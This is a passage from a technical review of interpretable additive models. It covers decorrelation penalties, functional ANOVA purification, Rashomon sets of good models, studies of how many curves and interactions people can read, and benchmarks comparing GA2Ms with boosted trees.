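The remedy that Siems and colleagues propose is to penalize correlation between the curves during training. They add $\lambda R_\perp$ to the prediction error, where

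$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\operatorname{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j)\big)\big|$$

is the average absolute correlation between the contributions of two covariates. If all these correlations are zero, the curves can't cancel each other out. The variance of their sum then equals the sum of their variances, which is zero only if every curve is flat.

On the house price data, the penalty reduced $R_\perp$ from about 0.2 to 0.05 and increased the test error by about 10%, from about 0.58 to 0.64. The population and households curves became nearly flat, and the importance of each covariate varied less between runs. Both changes help someone reading the model.

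But the penalty does not produce a unique answer. When two covariates are identical, one model can use only the first and another only the second, and both have a penalty of zero. In simulations by Siems and colleagues, the choice between identical covariates was arbitrary. When the correlation was 0.9, the penalized models more often picked the covariate that truly mattered, but not always. On the house-price data, the importance of longitude and latitude fell into two clusters, because some runs relied on longitude and others on latitude. Each model looks tidier as a result, and a researcher who trains only one may not notice that the choice was arbitrary.

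Zhang and colleagues add that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. They generated data from

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2,$$

with normally distributed covariates that had a correlation of 0.9, and trained first-order NAMs with increasingly strong penalties. The correlation between the two curves' outputs fell, but a nonlinear dependence remained. Correlation measures only straight-line relationships. With these covariates, for example, $x_2^2$ has no correlation with $x_1$, although $x_1$ explains about two-thirds of its variation. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying penalties that also detect nonlinear dependence, such as the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Such a penalty would still not settle which of two identical covariates to use.

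### Effects that move between curves and interactions

Zhang and colleagues describe the individual effects in their example as sloping downward, because $-0.1x_1$ and $-0.1x_2$ have negative slopes. But the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so the same function is also

$$0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 - x_2|.$$

Now both single functions slope upward. The two formulas agree for every possible input, so no data could favor one over the other.

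This freedom appears as soon as a model has interactions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, by Benjamin Lengerich and colleagues, and Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, a paper on neural networks that learn which covariates to combine, give examples based on a product of two covariates:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 &= -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2)\\
&= (x_1 + 1)(x_2 + 1) - 1.
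\end{aligned}$$

The curve for $x_1$ rises in the first form and falls in the second, and the third form has no curve for $x_1$. Park, Kim and Kim conclude that nobody should interpret the components of their network in the form that training produces.

The person approving a model has more reason to worry here than with concurvity. The two models of age and year of birth were different functions, each with correct plots, whereas these three sets of plots all describe the same function. The components always add up to the right score, but a reader who looks only at the curve for $x_1$ can conclude that the score rises with $x_1$, falls with it or does not depend on it.

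### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The usual solution is to adopt a rule that allows only one division. The functional ANOVA decomposition gives as much as possible to the constant and the single functions, and leaves to each interaction only what simpler components cannot express. The statistician Giles Hooker, one of Lengerich's co-authors, had earlier developed a version for covariates that depend on each other. It requires

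$$\int f_S(x_S)\, w(x_S)\, dx_j = 0 \qquad \text{for every } j \in S,$$

where $w(x_S)$ is the density of the covariates in group $S$. For a heat map, this means that every row and every column must average zero when each cell counts in proportion to how common it is. The decomposition is then unique, as long as the covariates don't determine one another exactly, as age and year of birth do.

Lengerich and colleagues call the process of putting a fitted model into this form purification. Their algorithm works on any model whose components are tables of values, such as one built from trees:

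1. Take a row of an interaction table, compute its weighted average, subtract the average from the row and add it to the single function for that row's covariate.
2. Do the same for the other rows and then for the columns, and repeat until they all average zero.
3. Move the average of each single function into the constant.

For higher-order interactions, the algorithm starts with the largest groups and works down. It adds back elsewhere every amount it subtracts, so the predictions stay the same. If all the cells have equal weight, one pass through the rows and columns is enough. In tests with random weights, the first pass moved almost everything.

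The function $x_1x_2$ is a small example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 0 or 1, like the flips of two fair coins, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. At the start, the whole function is in the interaction table, with a 1 where both covariates are 1 and zeros elsewhere. The row for $x_1 = 1$ contains 0 and 1, so the algorithm moves its average of 1/2 into the curve for $x_1$ and leaves −1/2 and 1/2. The row for $x_1 = 0$ has nothing to move. The column for $x_2 = 1$ now contains 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4, and the column for $x_2 = 0$ contains 0 and −1/2, with an average of −1/4. These averages go into the curve for $x_2$. Finally, the curve for $x_1$, with values 0 and 1/2, gives up its average of 1/4 to the constant. The result is

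| | Both 0 | Only $x_1$ is 1 | Only $x_2$ is 1 | Both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Function of $x_1$ | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Function of $x_2$ | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Interaction | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before purification, it seemed that neither covariate had an effect of its own. Afterward, each has an effect as large as the interaction.

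In real models, purification mattered most when the fitting method had not kept the single functions separate. Lengerich and colleagues trained ordinary boosted trees with two splits, which can represent pairs but give no priority to single functions. For California house prices, the original heat map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean, but the purified map did not. Purification usually changed GA2Ms less, which fit the single functions first. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, the age curve stayed almost the same, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function involved in many interactions, changed noticeably.

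Some of the purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification can't add jaggedness to the model, so it must already have been in the heat maps, where it was harder to see.

### The same function in a different population

The functional ANOVA decomposition depends on the weights as well as on the function. If the covariates are independent, the purified curve for $x_1$ in $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ has a slope of 1 plus the average of $x_2$. The curve rises if $x_2$ averages 0, is flat if $x_2$ averages −1, and falls if $x_2$ averages −2. So each of the three forms above shows the right slope for $x_1$ in some population.

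Correlation changes the division too. Take $x_1x_2$ again, and suppose that both covariates are still 1 half the time but now usually agree. Both are 1 with probability 0.4, both are 0 with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed combinations has probability 0.1. Three reasonable rules now give three different answers:

| Rule | Constant | Function of $x_1$ at 0 and 1 | Interaction, both 0 | Interaction, only one is 1 | Interaction, both 1 |
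|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the covariates as independent | 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weight by the true probabilities | 0.4 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Use conditional averages | 0.4 | −0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The function for $x_2$ is the same as for $x_1$, and in every row the components add up to $x_1x_2$. The second rule is Hooker's. In the cases with $x_1 = 1$, the interaction is 0.1 with probability 0.4 and −0.4 with probability 0.1, so $0.4 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0$, as the rule requires.

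The third rule sets the function of $x_1$ to the average outcome among cases with that value of $x_1$, minus the overall average. When $x_1 = 1$, the other covariate is also 1 in 80% of cases, so the function is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. This value includes some of the effect of the other covariate. When both covariates are 1, the overall average plus the two single-covariate functions overstates the outcome by 0.2, so the interaction is −0.2. Under the other two rules, the interaction is positive in this case.

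Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prefer conditional averages and offer a way to interpret such signs. They call an interaction synergistic if its covariance with the whole function is positive and redundant if it is negative. With independent coins, the interaction in $x_1x_2$ is synergistic, with a covariance of 0.0625. In the population with correlated covariates, the same function has a redundant interaction under conditional averages, with a covariance of −0.08, because each covariate already provides much of the information that the other does.

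They argue that rules that ignore the correlation emphasize the algebra of the model too much and the statistics of the data too little. That is a good reason for a researcher studying the data to use conditional averages. Someone checking the model may prefer a rule that doesn't credit a covariate with the effects of others correlated with it. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the same choice arises with Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among covariates, where two common versions correspond to different decompositions.

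A purified plot should therefore state which distribution the analyst used. Lengerich and colleagues purified a model of reoffending using the training data, a uniform distribution and a mixture of the two, and found that the strength of the single effects varied considerably with the choice. They recommend the true distribution of the covariates, but concede that it is seldom known. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the distribution of the training data and notes that the decomposition depends on this choice. A hospital that takes over a model from another hospital could purify it again using its own patients' data and get different curves, while every prediction stayed the same.

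### Building the rule into the network

Purification applies the rule after training, whereas *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) builds it into the network. In its model, ANOVA-TPNN, each function of one covariate is a weighted sum of smooth steps, with heights adjusted so that every step averages zero over the data. An interaction is a sum of products of such steps. Each factor averages zero over its own covariate, so the product averages zero over each of its covariates, and training can never move the effect of one covariate into an interaction.

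They measured how much the components changed when the training data and starting values changed. Lower scores mean more stable components:

| Data | ANOVA-TPNN, order 1 | NAM, order 1 | ANOVA-TPNN, order 2 | NAM, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.012 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| Wine quality | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.087 |
| Abalone | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| Credit | 0.021 | 0.069 | 0.036 | 0.089 |

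ANOVA-TPNN was more stable than the NAM on all nine datasets tested, at both orders. The rule for interactions can't explain the gain at order 1, where there are no interactions. Part of the reason may be ANOVA-TPNN's simpler building blocks, since smooth steps don't produce odd shapes as easily as deep networks do.

A test on simulated data is better evidence for the rule itself. Park, Kong and colleagues ranked the components of second-order models by importance and checked whether the true components ranked highest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. ANOVA-TPNN scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on three simulated functions, and the NAM with pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.38. The NAM did worse than chance, probably because its unrestricted pair functions absorbed effects that belonged to single covariates. A user who looked only at that model's highest-ranked components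 would mostly have seen the wrong plots.

*Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) reports that a Bayesian version gives even more stable components. All these methods make a model's plots more consistent, but ANOVA-TPNN applies its rule as if the covariates were independent. It therefore doesn't resolve concurvity, and stable curves can still misrepresent which of two related covariates matters.

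### Showing many good models

If the data support several models, an analyst can show more than one. The statistician Leo Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within some tolerance of the best model's. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that these models can differ in both their predictions and the covariates they rely on. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), some additive models may use a few covariates with complicated curves while others use many covariates with simple ones, and some may need interactions that others do not.

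Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, found a way to compute such a set. Their curves are step functions, so a list of step heights $\omega$ describes each model completely. The loss combines prediction error with penalties on large steps and on the number of steps. Many of their examples include all models whose loss is at most 1% above the minimum. For a fixed choice of where the steps occur, they approximate this set by an ellipsoid,

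$$(\omega - \omega_c)^\top Q\, (\omega - \omega_c) \le 1,$$

where $\omega_c$ is a model in the center and the matrix $Q$ sets how far the step heights can move in each direction. If two curves can trade effects, the ellipsoid is long in the direction that raises one and lowers the other.

A reader can use the set to check how much a conclusion depends on the choice of model. Zhong and colleagues computed the lowest and highest importance of each covariate across all good models. In diabetes data, blood glucose was important even in the model that relied on it least, so a reader can be fairly confident that any good model of this type needs it. A covariate whose lowest importance is near zero might matter a lot or not at all.

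They also looked at a sudden dip in the curve for a blood-oxygen measure in a model of deaths in intensive care. Of 10,000 models sampled from the set, 7,012 (70%) had the dip. In some of the others, the curve jumped up at the same place. Only about one patient in 8,300 had a value in that range, so the height of the curve there hardly affects the loss. The dip is near 330, and Agarwal and colleagues had found that missing measurements were filled in with the average, 332. Filled-in averages should make a range crowded, though, so the sudden change may be in a narrow gap beside them. The share of sampled models with a dip is not the probability that the dip is real.

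Users can also request a shape. The blood pressure curve in the diabetes model had a jump at about 60, and in 0.04 seconds the program found an equally good model whose curve only falls. When asked to flatten the jump completely, it found no model in the set that did so, and the closest one still had a small step. This is safer than redrawing a curve by hand, because the program shows when the requested shape doesn't fit the data. But users can often get the curve they expected to see, so they learn little about the world from getting it.

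Zhang and colleagues conclude that giving experts a set of solutions currently looks like the best compromise for understanding the data. They think one identifiable model may be enough for automating decisions, where the main requirement is predictable behavior. Having many good models may also be useful. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noisy data lead to large Rashomon sets, which are likely to include simple models.

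The main drawback is that the reader now has many sets of curves to take in. Zhong and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the steps can be placed in so many ways, and suggest that a well-designed interactive display might help. Ranges of importance partly help by condensing all these sets into two numbers per covariate, but they don't show the curves' shapes.

Agreement among the models in the set does not prove them right either. A set computed from a sample can leave out models that would be good in the whole population. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025), which studies the importance of covariates when some causes are unrecorded, widens the tolerance so that the set very probably includes those models. Without this wider tolerance, every good model can share the same mistake. For example, nearly every accurate model of the pneumonia data would probably show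 asthma lowering the risk, and a reader who trusted that agreement would draw the same dangerous conclusion as a reader of one curve.

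## How many curves and interactions people can read

A set of good models is useful only if someone can read it, and even a single model can have hundreds of plots. Experiments suggest that people can follow an interaction among at most about four covariates. There is no such clear cutoff for the number of curves, but each additional curve takes time to read and makes the others harder to remember.

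### Interactions among four and five covariates

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues measured how many interacting variables people can follow. They recruited 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with graphs of interactions. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up data on an everyday topic, with an incomplete description beside it. Participants completed the description by choosing the wording that matched the graph.

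One description was about preferences for fresh and frozen cakes. Suppose that people rate eight kinds of cake like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain carrot | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Iced carrot | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The preference for fresh cakes is larger for carrot than for chocolate, by 1 if the cakes are plain and by 3 if they are iced. The three-way interaction is the gap between these two differences, 2. A fourth covariate, such as price, would require two tables like this one, and the reader would have to compare the 2 from one table with the matching number from the other. A fifth would add another layer of comparison.

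Halford and colleagues separated the effect of interaction order from the effect of the amount of material by comparing one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions. Together, the two-way interactions also took eight bars and about as many words. Every covariate had only two values.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, quoted comments on the four-way problems such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Confidence also fell, so the participants seem to have noticed the difficulty. But Halford warned that an overloaded person may simplify a task by leaving something out. Someone approving a model could likewise ignore one of the covariates in a component.

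These results cast doubt on whether people can read the components of order five that Enouen and Liu allow. Experienced readers could not interpret interactions among five yes-or-no covariates, even though these have only 32 combinations, far fewer than the 400 cells of a heat map. The size of the table is therefore a poor guide to difficulty at high orders. Slicing a component into heat maps makes its values visible, but the reader still has to compare the slices.

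The limit applies to understanding an interaction as a whole. A person could still calculate a prediction from a five-way component by finding the right bar among 32, without understanding the overall pattern.

Other relations among four things can be much easier. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave 220 students premises such as B < G and G > K and asked them to put the letters in order. The average score was 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. Preparation may matter too. In another of their experiments, students learned about statistical interactions better after completing analogies between distant subjects, such as a furnace burning coal and a stomach digesting food.

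### Why a sum of curves can exceed the limit

A first-order model with 30 covariates may still be within human ability, even though 30 is more than four. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to a planning puzzle, describes two ways people make a complex task manageable. In segmentation, they split the task into parts and deal with them one at a time. In chunking, they combine several variables into one, as drivers do when they read their speed from a dial without thinking about distance and time.

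A reader can work through a sum of curves one covariate at a time, looking up the contribution of age, writing down 0.9, and going on to blood pressure. The reader only has to keep a running total. An interaction can't be split this way because the reader has to consider all of its covariates together, which is why Halford and colleagues used interactions to measure how many variables people can process at once. That limit therefore applies to each component separately, and a model with 40 heat maps, each showing two covariates, is still within it.

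Chunking can reduce the order of a component. A model that uses speed in place of distance and time may need only one curve where it would otherwise need a heat map. But the speed curve alone does not show how the prediction changes with time. Chunking may also explain why a reader can easily follow a rule about patients who are over 80, have cancer and have low blood pressure. The reader can think of those patients as one group.

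Segmentation works less well when covariates depend on each other. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem with the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*. Their model of deaths in intensive care had a curve for the total score and separate curves for the partial scores that add up to it. A patient whose eye-opening score improves also gets a higher total, so the reader must combine two curves to see the effect. With many such covariates, a reader may have to consider a group of curves at once, even in a model without interactions.

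Working memory limits how many curves a person can compare without looking back at them. The psychologist Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the capacity of the central memory store at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues cite Cowan's work to justify their shared curves, but the example with ten covariates and eight motifs still has 36 curves, far more than five. Reading time is a better argument for having fewer curves, because readers don't have to memorize plots that are on the page.

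### Reading time for 4 and 12 curves

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, developed a formula for the mental effort of reading a page of charts. They divide each curve into "visual chunks" at its peaks and troughs, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. They draw a straight-line effect either as its own line chart or as one bar in a shared bar chart, where the length of the bar gives the slope. The total load is proportional to

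$$C + \alpha S + \beta B,$$

where $C$ is the number of chunks in all the curves together, $S$ is the number of straight-line charts and $B$ is the number of bars. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ allow a straight line or a bar to take more or less effort than one chunk of a curve. Covariates that the model leaves out add nothing.

To calibrate the formula, they measured how long 305 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, took to study charts of a model of Boston house prices. Each person saw one of 27 versions, which had 4, 8 or 12 covariates and different mixtures of curves and straight lines. The participants had to memorize the charts, so their times are probably longer than those of someone who can look back. The best fit for the reading time $t$ was

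$$\log t = 0.385N - 0.073C + 0.071S + 0.049B + \text{other terms}.$$

$N$ is the number of charts with curves. The other terms are a constant and adjustments for the reader's age and accuracy of recall.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how reading time grows with the number of curves. The curves in the study had about 3.4 chunks each, so one more curve adds

$$0.385 - 0.073 \times 3.4 \approx 0.136$$

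to the logarithm of the time. Going from 4 curves to 12 adds eight times as much, or about 1.09. Abdul and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, and the answer depends heavily on it. With natural logarithms, 12 curves take about three times as long as 4. With base 10, they take about 12 times as long.

Natural logarithms are more plausible. With base 10, a person who needed two minutes for 4 curves would need about 24 minutes for 12, but the whole survey took 30 to 40 minutes, including a tutorial, memory tests and many questions. With natural logarithms, three times as many curves take three times as long, as one would expect if each curve took about the same time. The time increases less for straight lines, where going from 4 to 12 multiplies it by about 1.8 for line charts and 1.5 for bars.

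These estimates are uncertain, because the formula explains only 34% of the variance in log reading time. It also shouldn't be used for much larger models, because nobody in the study saw more than 12 curves. The formula adds about 15% to reading time for every extra curve, so it predicts that 30 curves would take almost 12 times as long to read as 12.

The negative coefficient for chunks is odd because it implies that people read a set of curves faster when the curves have more bends. Abdul and colleagues suggest that readers process several chunks in one batch. A simpler explanation is that the number of chunks in their charts was nearly proportional to the number of curves, so a regression can hardly separate the two effects.

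### Remembering curves and using them

In a second experiment, Abdul and colleagues compared three explanations of house prices: a sparse linear model drawn as bars, a full GAM drawn as curves, and their own method, COGAM. COGAM smooths some curves, replaces others with straight lines and drops the least useful covariates. They chose a COGAM that was about as accurate as the GAM and, by their formula, about as easy to read as the linear model. Each participant saw only one of the three. The experiment had 398 participants, although the reported group sizes add up to 381.

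People spent longer studying the GAM than either of the other explanations and remembered it less well. To test memory, the researchers asked participants to redraw the curves and reset the slopes, turned the results into a working model, and compared its predictions with those of the original. One participant said that some factors "didn't seem much different from random noise". Participants found it much easier to recognize charts than to reproduce them. When they saw a chart without its label, they matched it to the right covariate about equally often with all three explanations, scoring 3.16 out of 4 on average.

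The ranking changed when people could look at the charts again. The researchers asked them how much the price would change if one covariate changed from one value to another, which is close to Weld and Bansal's test of intelligibility. Answers were most accurate with the GAM, followed by COGAM and then the linear model. A reader can compare two heights on a curve but has to multiply the slope by the change when using a bar, and several participants complained about the arithmetic or got confused by negative slopes.

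This supports the argument that a reader needs only one curve to answer a question about one covariate. More curves made the model harder to learn, but people could still use the curves in front of them. But the questions told participants which covariate to look at. Someone looking for an unexpected fault, like the one Caruana and colleagues found for chronic lung disease, has to go through all the curves.

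The participants were also better than average at reading charts. Only 21% of the 1,858 people who started the second experiment passed the screening test, and the rate in the first was similar. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users are not qualified enough to interpret such explanations. Their paper reports contradictory results on how easy the explanations felt, so those results can't be used to support any of the three.

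### Peaks and troughs

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, tested the effect of bends directly. They fitted three kinds of GAM to 20 datasets and chose 144 of the 1,120 curves to cover a wide range of shapes. They removed the labels so participants would respond only to the shape. The 57 participants rated the mental effort of reading a curve from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high), and at least 12 of them rated each curve.

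The best single predictor of the average rating was the number of peaks and troughs. If a curve has $k$ of them, the predicted effort is

$$1.724 + 1.377 \ln(1 + k).$$

| Peaks and troughs | Predicted effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 4.40 |
| 50 | 7.14 |

The last three rows describe curves that the three kinds of GAM produced for the same covariate. A developer could therefore reduce the reader's effort considerably by changing the fitting method, without removing any covariates. The first bend adds almost a full point, while a 51st would add less than 0.03.

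The formula explains 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings but is less reliable for individual readers. When participants had to say which of two curves took more effort, the formula predicted their choice correctly 75.4% of the time and incorrectly 15.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two curves had the same number of bends. Even the average ratings predicted only 80.3% of these choices, so much of the formula's error comes from differences between people.

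A reader can also misunderstand a model whose curves take little effort to read. The misleading flat curves for two drugs that each work only without the other would get the lowest possible effort score. Kruschel and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that more people misread values from curves with higher predicted effort, so the score is a reasonable warning about reading errors, at least for one curve at a time. They didn't test several curves together, so adding up the scores of 30 curves would not give a valid score for the model.

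### Doctors reading curves and heat maps

Hegselmann and colleagues tested curves and heat maps on twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany. Their model of deaths in intensive care had 34 functions of one covariate and 34 of two. After a ten-minute video, the doctors examined four functions of each kind on an interactive display that showed the exact value under the cursor. Half of the functions agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

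The doctors answered 91% of the questions correctly when they only had to read off values. They correctly judged 83% of statements about the shape of each function, such as whether the risk is lowest at a respiratory rate of around 20 breaths per minute. Guessing would give 50%, so people who knew the answer two-thirds of the time and guessed otherwise would be expected to score 83%. The doctors' median confidence was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels, and Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand the functions.

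The researchers found no large difference between curves and heat maps. This is encouraging for GA2Ms, but the test may have made heat maps look easier than they usually are. The researchers picked the eight functions by hand, favoring ones with relevant medical content, and noticed as they chose that heat maps were often harder to interpret because the colors were faint and the highest and lowest points were hard to find. Several doctors made the same complaint. Others disliked functions that fluctuated with small changes in a covariate, which fits Koike's argument for allowing each pair function only one simple hill or valley.

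The doctors' agreement on which functions should stay in the model was barely better than chance, at 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some accepted most functions and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. Two doctors can therefore read the same curve correctly and still repair the model differently.

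In a later project at the same hospital, two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours inspecting an entire explainable boosting machine that predicted which patients would return to intensive care within three days. It had 80 curves and five heat maps, so the inspection took an average of about three minutes per function. At that pace, a model with 30 curves and heat maps for all 435 pairs would take about 22 hours.

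The team removed 18 of the 85 functions, including all five heat maps, which were the most important functions by the model's own measure. They could see what a heat map contained but struggled to work out what it meant for patients. One heat map combined constipation drugs with white blood cell count, which doctors don't usually consider together. Reading the curves was more productive. The team noticed that the hospital had changed how it measured blood clotting, and removed five curves that no longer applied. They also caught themselves inventing explanations for some functions without clear evidence, and tended to trust the model more when a function was hard to interpret.

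An automatic procedure selected the heat maps in this project, whereas Hegselmann and colleagues chose theirs for a test. That may be why the doctors coped well with Hegselmann's maps and rejected the automatically selected ones. If so, how familiar the pairs of covariates are may matter as much to a reader as how many there are.

### Replacing heat maps with several curves

An interaction doesn't have to appear as a heat map. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a model that gives a covariate different curves under different conditions. For bike rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. In symbols, the score is

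$$\beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j^{(r_j)}(x_j),$$

where $r_j$ says which of covariate $j$'s curves to use and depends on simple conditions on the other covariates. With up to two conditions, a covariate can have at most four curves. A curve for working days in the second year of the data shows a three-way interaction as a single line. In the GA2M that the researchers used for comparison, the effect of the hour was spread over one curve and seven heat maps.

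In one study, 25 people each answered questions using both conditional curves and the GA2M's heat maps. The participants answered more accurately with the curves.

In the bike model, temperature has different conditional curves for day and night, so changing the hour can also change the contribution of temperature. The hour plot marks this switch with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the jump, but the reader also has to look at the temperature plot to find the size of the jump.

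*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) uses curves to show interactions among any number of covariates, but only for one case at a time, so the user doesn't learn how the covariates combine in general. The tool works with any model, additive or not. To explain predicted bike rentals on a winter weekend, for example, it first plots the average prediction at each hour over all the data. When the user adds the weekend, it draws a second curve from similar days only. Adding winter narrows the data further. At each step the user mainly compares the new curve with the previous one, which avoids the nested comparisons in Halford's task.

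Five machine learning experts tried the tool. All quickly understood the curves for one covariate, but some needed help when they added more. All five struggled with the view that separated a covariate's own effect from its interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. For example, winter lowers rentals overall, which shifts the whole curve down, but it lowers them especially in the morning, which also changes the curve's shape.

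Five experts are too few to estimate how common the difficulty is, and the researchers recorded whether they felt they understood, without testing them. The result is still a concern for GA2Ms, because readers must combine the separate effects with the interactions, which are shown in different curves and heat maps. If experts find the distinction hard with a tutor present, a doctor reading a heat map without help may well mistake a correction for the full effect.

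None of these experiments varied both the number of functions and their order independently. Halford and colleagues changed the order of an interaction, and Abdul and colleagues changed the number of curves. The comparison of conditional curves with heat maps changed both the number of plots and their type, so either could explain the difference in accuracy. These results don't show how many curves are as hard to read as one heat map, which a developer would need to know to choose between a longer list of curves and a shorter list that includes heat maps.

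## How much accuracy low-order models give up

Low-order models are easier to read but may predict less accurately. On many tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income, additive models with single-variable curves and pairwise interactions are about as accurate as boosted trees, which can use higher-order interactions. The additive models do much worse on a few tables, and they lose a lot of accuracy on photographs.

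### Benchmarks on many datasets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other models on 20 datasets, ten for regression and ten for classification. Two of the other models were classical interpretable ones (linear or logistic regression, and decision trees), and five were black boxes (random forests, two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost and CatBoost, and two neural networks). The comparison took 68,500 runs, including an extensive search for good settings. Zschech and colleagues had made the same claim in 2022, based on a smaller benchmark that they summarized for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

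This conclusion means that a readable model doesn't have to be less accurate, though GAMs could still be less accurate on some of the 20 datasets. Kruschel and colleagues judged interpretability from properties of the models, such as smoothness and sparsity, so their benchmark doesn't show that people could read the accurate models.

*Rethinking GA2Ms*, by George Dimitriadis and colleagues, reports a much larger comparison, testing one GA2M on the 300 datasets of TALENT, a public benchmark that already had results for about 30 other models. This GA2M has a function for every covariate and every pair of covariates. Each single-covariate function combines splines with 4, 16 and 64 knots (the points where a spline's pieces join), so it can follow both broad trends and fine detail. The pair functions use products of these splines.

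The GA2M ranked 11th of 29 on the 100 regression datasets and 7th of 32 on both the 120 binary and the 80 multiclass classification datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues did not tune its settings, so it could probably do better. Models of order one did worse in their experiments, and adding triples brought no significant improvement in early tests, so these results support stopping at pairs. But their model keeps all the pairs, and a model with only a few might rank lower.

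### What an average can hide

Rankings don't show how much accuracy a model loses, but Dimitriadis and colleagues also report the R² of their GA2M and of LightGBM, a popular kind of boosted tree, for 22 of the regression datasets. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

The GA2M had a higher R² than LightGBM on 15 of the 22 datasets, and its average R² was higher by 0.009. On average, then, limiting the model to pairwise interactions did not reduce accuracy. But on the kin8nm dataset, the GA2M had an R² of 0.611 and LightGBM 0.824, so the GA2M left more than twice as much variance unexplained. The data come from a simulated robot arm with eight joints, and the position of the end of the arm depends on all the joint angles together.

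A GA2M is a reasonable default for someone choosing one method for many tables, because it will usually lose little accuracy. The average loss is a much weaker guide for a single table, which may be like the robot arm data, where the loss is large. The safest check is to fit an unrestricted model as well and compare the two.

Billa and colleagues make a similar point about averages, showing on 216 datasets how much the results of interpretable models depend on the data. On the 137 regression datasets, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were consistently among the best. The methods had no stable ranking on the 79 classification datasets, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. The study tested no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable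 model.

### Cases unlike the training data

Models in use often have to predict cases unlike the ones they were trained on. To measure accuracy on such cases, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a connected region from the middle of each dataset, trained models on the rest and tested them on the removed cases. A search algorithm adjusted the region to make the removed cases as hard as possible for a simple model to predict.

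Both models did worse on the removed cases than on ordinary test cases, but the GA2M's R² fell by less on 18 of the 22 datasets. Its drop was smaller by 0.247 on average (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488).

This may be because each component takes only one or two covariates. Suppose the removed region contains all the 80-year-olds with low blood pressure and a high temperature. The training data still include other 80-year-olds and other patients with low blood pressure, so each component has relevant cases to learn from, whereas a model that uses all three covariates at once has no cases with that combination.

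The average overstates the advantage, though. Two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, account for more than 60% of the advantage, and without them the average falls to 0.10. Neither model was useful for predicting laptop prices.

| Data | GA2M, ordinary cases | LightGBM, ordinary cases | GA2M, removed region | LightGBM, removed region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.934 | 0.909 | 0.750 | 0.478 |
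| Robot arm | 0.611 | 0.824 | 0.119 | 0.474 |
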